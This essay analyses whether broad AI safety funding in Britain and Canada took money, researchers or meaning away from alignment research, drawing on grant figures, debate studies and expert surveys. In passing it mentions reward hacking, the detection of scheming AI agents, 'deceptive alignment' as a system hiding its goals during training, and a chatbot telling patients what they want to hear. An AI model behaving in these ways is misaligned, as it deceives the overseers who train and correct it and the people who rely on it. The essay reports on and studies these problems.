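AI companies seem to have made little use of cognitive scientists. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, says that cognitive science has so far had a "limited role" in how leading AI systems are developed. They call this a missed opportunity, though companies may have judged other work more useful.

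A more radical objection is that AI models could replace the human participants. People are slow and expensive, and Irving and Askell thought training an advanced system might take tens of thousands of them. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges, about 150 for each human decision. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate as a way to produce training rewards when human supervision is scarce. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

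Whether AI judges can replace human participants depends on what the participants are for. If a developer only wants correct verdicts, AI judges may be better. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants, and it judged 78.5% of claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70% for the people. In Carro and colleagues' study, commercial models without assigned beliefs reached a final accuracy of between 79% and 96%, far above the human judges. But the models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so their scores are weaker evidence of how well they would judge questions that nobody has answered yet.

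To show how people judge, AI participants have to make the same mistakes as people, and so far they do not. After debates, Rahman and colleagues' imitation judges agreed with the human judges only 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human accuracy, but its effect on AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A team that tested only Gemma would have concluded that debate was harmful and might have abandoned a method that seems to help people.

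Newer models may not solve this problem. Marcel Binz of Helmholtz Munich is scheduled to give a talk at Voudouris and colleagues' workshop titled "Post-training makes language models less human-like". If that is right, the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant also makes it a worse substitute for a person in these experiments.

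## Whether breadth took money, people or meaning from alignment

Alignment researchers can use experiments on human judges directly, but most of the public money for broad AI safety research went to other subjects, such as workplaces, courts and policing. That work may be worth its cost and still leave alignment worse off. Such a loss, called dilution here, can happen in three ways:

- A funder displaces money if it pays for a study of hospitals with funds that would otherwise have gone to alignment. Good evidence would be a strong alignment proposal that lost to a broader one in the same competition, or a budget decision in which officials chose between the two.
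- A funder displaces people if its grants draw researchers away from alignment. To show this, someone would have to find out what those researchers would have done without the grant.
- A funder makes "safety" vaguer if ministers or donors come to believe they are supporting alignment when they are supporting something else. Evidence would be a decision that went wrong as a result, such as a refusal to fund alignment because a general safety programme seemed to cover it.

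### How much money was at stake

The 20 systemic grants were worth up to £200,000 each, so AISI spent at most £4 million on them, about 15% of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Responsible AI UK (RAI UK) originally had £31 million, more than the whole Alignment Project, although UKRI's own contribution was probably closer to £25 million.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024, or about £9 million at the article's exchange rate. The systemic grants cost a little under half that amount. RAI UK cost more than three times Open Philanthropy's 2024 figure, but it is spending the money over about five years, or roughly £6 million a year.

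These totals are upper limits on the loss. If a programme costs *B* and a share *f* of its money would otherwise have gone to alignment, the loss to alignment is *f* × *B*. The table shows this loss for three values of *f* and converts it into Alignment Project grants at their average size of £450,000.

| Programme | If none could have gone to alignment | If a tenth could | If all of it could |
|---|---|---|---|
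| Systemic grants (£4m) | £0 | £0.4m, about 1 grant | £4m, about 9 grants |
| Responsible AI UK (£31m) | £0 | £3.1m, about 7 grants | £31m, about 69 grants |

Probably less than a tenth of RAI UK's money would otherwise have gone to alignment. UKRI planned the consortium in 2022, three years before the Alignment Project opened, and without it would more likely have spent the money on other AI research. The share could be higher for the systemic grants, because AISI had a direct interest in alignment. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) presents the grants as an addition that would "extend AISI's activities", but AISI may still have paid for them out of a fixed budget.

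Some of the systemic money also went to alignment research. Yali Du's project on cooperation between agents and the Oxford project on hard choices could have received up to £400,000 between them. If a tenth of the systemic money would otherwise have gone to alignment, those two grants may have made up for the whole loss.

The UK was spending more on technical safety than on the broad programmes. ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project's £27 million add up to £86 million, more than twice the £39 million for the systemic grants and RAI UK, which includes the £4 million that UKRI added later. The comparison is rough, since ARIA also contributed to the Alignment Project and companies supplied part of that project's budget. Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that the broad programmes deprived technical work of public funding in Britain.

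### Where the two kinds of work compete

AISI's systemic safety grants excluded work on models, so funding social scientists through them did not displace alignment proposals within the same call. If AISI had turned away every social scientist who applied, a team with a new training method would still have been out of scope, and the money would have gone to more projects on confidential computing or agents in telecoms. Any displacement must have happened earlier, when officials divided up the budget, and they have not said that they weighed systemic safety against alignment.

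Money cut from social science does not automatically go to alignment. When NSF moved to close its social science directorate, the administration was also proposing to halve the agency's budget.

Alignment competes directly with other work for grants only when a call is open to both, as AISI's Challenge Fund of March 2025 was. According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, its four priorities were safeguards against misuse, methods of controlling AI, alignment with human intentions, and the resilience of systems and infrastructure. A team that wanted to protect hospitals from AI failures could therefore have taken a grant that an alignment team needed. AISI does not seem to have published the winners by priority, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

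The UK government (2025) said the fund would favour projects that would not go ahead without its support. That rule helps a funder avoid paying for work that someone else would have funded, but it does not help the funder choose between a hospital study and an alignment study when both need the money.

### Canada's mixed programme

Canada offers better evidence, because one organisation has run an open call, an alignment call and a call for social scientists within about a year. The federal government gave CA$27 million to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to lead research for the new Canadian AI Safety Institute. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) describes a programme ranging from discrimination and deepfakes to the loss of human control over AI.

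Its directors did set priorities, choosing to begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). They also ruled out research on AI's energy use and other environmental effects, to keep the focus on safety.

The first call funded ten projects at CA$100,000 each, which Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes one by one. Three are fairly close to alignment:

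- Yoshua Bengio is training AI to give more trustworthy explanations of a model's output, with the aim of building a monitor for AI agents.
- Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2018 paper comparing AI goals to incomplete contracts, is using debate to test and improve how AI agents reason about social norms.
- Sheila McIlraith is turning descriptions of good behaviour, such as a training manual, into formal rules for AI agents.

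The other seven deal with misinformation, privacy, attacks on models, automated chemistry laboratories, coding tools and testing AI in robots and cars. Computer scientists lead most of them, so alignment competed in this call mainly with other technical projects. Hadfield's project draws on economics, political science, cognitive science and the study of cultural evolution. If CIFAR had kept its wide range of topics but barred social scientists, it might have lost this alignment project and kept most of the projects that competed with it.

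CIFAR's largest grants are more troubling for alignment. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* reports that in November 2025 CIFAR launched two research networks with CA$700,000 each, one on bias against dialects and the other on AI-generated evidence in courts. That brought the year's awards to CA$2.4 million, of which the three alignment projects had received CA$300,000, or one-eighth. The money for one network could have funded seven more projects like Bengio's. But CIFAR has not said whether any alignment team applied to run a network, so it is unclear whether the networks took money from alignment.

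In 2026 CIFAR separated the two kinds of work. It funded four Canadian projects through the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One, led by Bei Jiang, uses statistics to estimate failures so rare that ordinary tests would never reveal them. A month later CIFAR funded eight projects under a call that required a lead researcher from the social sciences or humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

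| Announced | Who or what the call was for | Projects | Size of each grant | Close to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI safety in general | 10 | CA$100,000 | 3 |
| November 2025 | Research networks | 2 | CA$700,000 | 0 |
| February 2026 | Alignment | 4 | CA$165,000 for the first year | 4 |
| March 2026 | Leads from social science and the humanities | 8 | Up to CA$140,000 over two years | 2 |

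The last column is a judgement based on short descriptions. For March 2026 it includes a project by Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin to give language models a better grasp of social norms and institutions, and one by Clemens Possnig and colleagues on how a community could steer a model's behaviour. Possnig's team plans to use techniques such as quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on a question takes *n*² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four. This lets people show how strongly they feel, which a simple ranking does not record, but each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last.

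By this count, about 30% of the CA$4.2 million in awards went to alignment. The awards total only about 15% of CIFAR's CA$27 million. Some of the rest must pay for staff, fellowships and later years, but the dialect network probably didn't stop CIFAR from funding an alignment project it wanted.

Separate calls stop sociologists and machine-learning researchers from competing for the same grants, so the choice between them falls to whoever sets each call's budget. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), the call for social scientists, shows that a funder can reserve money for a discipline without giving up on alignment. It listed alignment as a priority topic and encouraged applicants to work with computer scientists, although the mix of disciplines counted for only 10% of a proposal's score.

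### Did alignment researchers go unfunded?

Diverting money from alignment matters more if good alignment proposals go unfunded. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted teams. The AI Security Institute had already judged every application on relevance, feasibility, originality, likely use and the team's ability, so the rejected proposals were probably serious. At £450,000 each, they would have cost about £18 million, and the whole systemic budget would have covered nine of them.

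Some of the 41 may not have deserved a grant. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals and may have found flaws that weren't visible in the short applications. But AISI had rejected some 700 teams at the first stage, and a few of those may have been better than they looked in 500 words. Teams that AISI turned down could also apply to other funders, such as the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that this fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, including Apollo Research, which received its grant for software to detect scheming AI agents.

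AISI committed its entire £27 million in one round, which suggests that it ran short of money before fundable ideas. If so, losing money to other fields was a more serious risk for alignment than losing people, at least among applicants.

By contrast, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) lists a shortage of researchers with the right technical skills among the obstacles to safety research. The two observations are compatible, since a field can have hundreds of applicants and still lack experienced specialists. Funding a sociologist who studies warehouse workers takes nobody away from alignment, because she would not have filled that gap. But 15 of the 20 systemic projects had at least one technical lead, and some of those people could have worked on alignment.

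Nobody has published evidence of what these researchers would otherwise have done, and such evidence would be hard to interpret. Jin, for example, works with Ratto and also leads one of Canada's four alignment projects, on mathematical guarantees for groups of AI agents. The work with Ratto may take time from the alignment project, or it may supply ideas about norms that the agents need.

The effects could last longer for younger researchers. Each of CIFAR's first ten projects could support two postdoctoral researchers, and someone who spends a year on misinformation may build a career on it. The scheme could also train people in the groups run by Bengio, Hadfield and McIlraith. The Alignment Project used breadth to bring people in. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris were established economists when they won their grant, and it drew their time from economics.

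Grant-makers' time is also scarce. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) warned prospective applicants to its call for technical safety research that replies would be slower than normal because most of the staff had moved on to later stages of the project. Alignment specialists who had to assess studies of trade unions and courts would have less time for proposals in their own field. AISI mostly avoided this problem in the systemic programme by letting UKRI recruit outside reviewers.

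### What the experts would fund

No one has yet surveyed experts on whether the next £1 million would do more for safety in a machine-learning laboratory or in a hospital, though such a survey could in principle settle the question.

O'Brien and colleagues came closest. They asked researchers to rate technical areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant how much solving the area's main problems would reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of damage. Tractability meant how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. They multiplied the two average ratings to get each area's "promise", out of 25. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for example, scored 19.7 (4.67 × 4.22).

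The list contained 105 areas, but O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and sociotechnical research so that the areas would be comparable. The results therefore cannot show that experts prefer alignment to social science. They are also fragile, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, they mostly rated areas they worked in, and the top-ranked area, which concerns predicting what abilities models will gain as they grow, received three ratings for importance.

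Even so, the survey casts some doubt on a simple division between valuable technical work and diluted systemic work. Research on how AI agents interact ranked consistently high, and AISI funded three projects on that subject as systemic safety. Respondents also considered confidential computing very important, but not tractable on a budget of $10 million. Imperial College London's systemic grant for confidential computing was less than 3% of that, so a critic could reasonably object to its size more than to its subject. Respondents favoured practical evaluation and monitoring over theory, which was prominent in the Alignment Project's agenda, so by their standards a funder can misdirect money within alignment too.

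*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities drawn up with the help of prominent safety researchers, including Bengio and Stuart Russell. It gives research on societal resilience its own section, alongside the monitoring of AI systems. This shows that leading technical researchers accept such work as part of safety, but it is little guide to how much money the work should get.

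The largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ranks dangers instead of research. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The 272 participants considered 24 risks. Even assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the harm, they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% each for AI with dangerous capabilities, for inequality and unemployment, and for the centralisation of power.

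Economists and political scientists can fairly cite this as a reason to study those last two risks, but a large risk is not always a good place to spend research money. If experts rate inequality as dangerous because governments will not act on what economists already know, another study would change little. Alignment research would also change little if developers ignored its findings.

### When better models pass for safer ones

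The best-known complaint about the meaning of "safety" targets technical research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. It examines whether popular safety tests measure anything beyond how capable a model is.

They first combined the results of a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models they studied. They then checked whether a safety test ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's correlation:

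- correlation = 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If a safety test ranks five models as the capability score does but swaps the top two, *D* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

Two common tests of alignment correlated with capability about as strongly as capability tests correlated with one another (67.5% on average). The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge marks answers to 80 questions, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score simply by training a bigger model. In a hospital, the bigger model might write clearer and fuller answers and win more votes, but still tell patients what they wanted to hear.

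Alignment researchers can reply that this discredits the tests, not alignment research. People who vote for the more helpful answer reward intelligence as well as good intentions, and neither test was designed to detect a capable system that hides its goals. Ren and colleagues partly agree. They say that if such dangerous cases persist in more capable models, existing benchmarks fail to capture them. Their data also come from models released by 2024, and a correlation across models cannot show whether a particular training method made a model safer.

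Companies already have good reason to make models that customers prefer, so a government that funds alignment should ask what a project would achieve beyond that.

It also suggests that the main threat to the meaning of "safety" came from machine learning rather than from sociologists. The confusion Ren and colleagues measured arose within that field, where it suits companies commercially. They propose reserving "safety" for research goals separable from general capability. Gina Neff's work with trade unions would easily pass this test, because a more capable model does not by itself give warehouse workers a way to report dangerous shifts. But Ren and colleagues devised the test for machine-learning research, and passing it does not make a project good.

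Broad programmes are open to their own kind of safetywashing. UKRI also wanted RAI UK to speed up the adoption of AI, so a minister who counted all of RAI UK's £31 million as safety spending would be exaggerating.

### The complaint that safety was too narrow

Some critics think the damage came instead from technical researchers, who had made "safety" too narrow. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued this in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in the journal Science. They noted that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The UK had just put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit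 the dangers of advanced AI.

The strength of this argument depends on what the approach includes. If it means studying models together with the people and institutions around them, it includes alignment and few would object, but the argument then doesn't help a funder decide how to divide the money. If it means studying institutions instead of models, "only" is wrong, because alignment also requires work on the models. Lazar seems to intend the first meaning. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, his research group describes the article as a call for more work that places AI's technical risks in their social context. He also helped organise a November 2023 meeting of safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

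*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and proposes treating every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research and judging each on its merits. This answers the charge of vagueness well, because a definition can be broad and still clear. It would include research on biased hiring software but not research to make a chatbot write faster. But reviewers would still have to compare the merits of a debate experiment with those of a hiring study, so a funder that adopts the broad definition will probably still need narrower categories to spend money sensibly.

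"Alignment" is one such category, and it is starting to broaden too. In its call for social scientists, CIFAR wrote of aligning AI with "social institutions, and long-term societal goals", which could cover almost any study of politics. One of the winners, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, is studying whether a chatbot's show of empathy leads people to trust it too much in medical settings. CIFAR calls this danger "deceptive alignment". Alignment researchers normally use that term for a system that behaves well during training to hide different goals, but people can trust a chatbot too much even if it has no hidden goals.

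Inzlicht's experiments could be valuable, particularly for hospitals. Still, an official who searched a list of grants for "deceptive alignment" might conclude that this project was Canadian-funded research on scheming AI. So far the confusion seems to have done little harm. CIFAR was funding four technical alignment projects at the same time, and there is no clear case of a funder rejecting alignment work because it thought a broader programme already covered it.

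### From safety to security

The British government itself narrowed the meaning. The original AI Safety Institute concentrated on threats such as biological weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent AI, but also gave some attention to societal risks like misinformation and bias (Meyer, 2025). In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its focus.

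Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were handling bias through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition. He kept alignment's central concern within the remit, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the UK government's announcement that the institute had focused on security from the start.

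In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics still worried that the government was abandoning safety for national security. They included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) presents the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI. It also warns that cyber vulnerabilities in the most advanced models could themselves threaten national security.

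Kyle's defence is partly reasonable, because a specialised institute can do its job better if another team handles fairness. But the same system can have both bias and security problems. A tool that wrongly flags people from one ethnic group as security threats is unfair, and it also wastes the time of officers who should be looking for real threats. Two separate teams might each leave that problem to the other.

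The change did not end AISI's research on people. After the renaming, it announced its 20 systemic awards, including one on disinformation during security incidents and another on tools for checking information, though it may have chosen some of them before then. In October 2026, UK AISI's home page still featured its experiments on political persuasion, and its *Jobs at AI Security Institute* page advertised for an engineer to lead technical work in a Human Influence team.

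AISI opened the Alignment Project five months after the renaming with about £15 million, and the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. This doesn't prove that breadth had been holding alignment back, because part of the money was private and Kyle did not link the two decisions in his letter.

The systemic programme fared worse. £4.5 million of its funding has still not been publicly linked to any award, an amount equal to one-sixth of the Alignment Project's budget. There is no evidence that AISI moved this money to alignment. If it did, alignment took money from the systemic programme rather than losing money to it.
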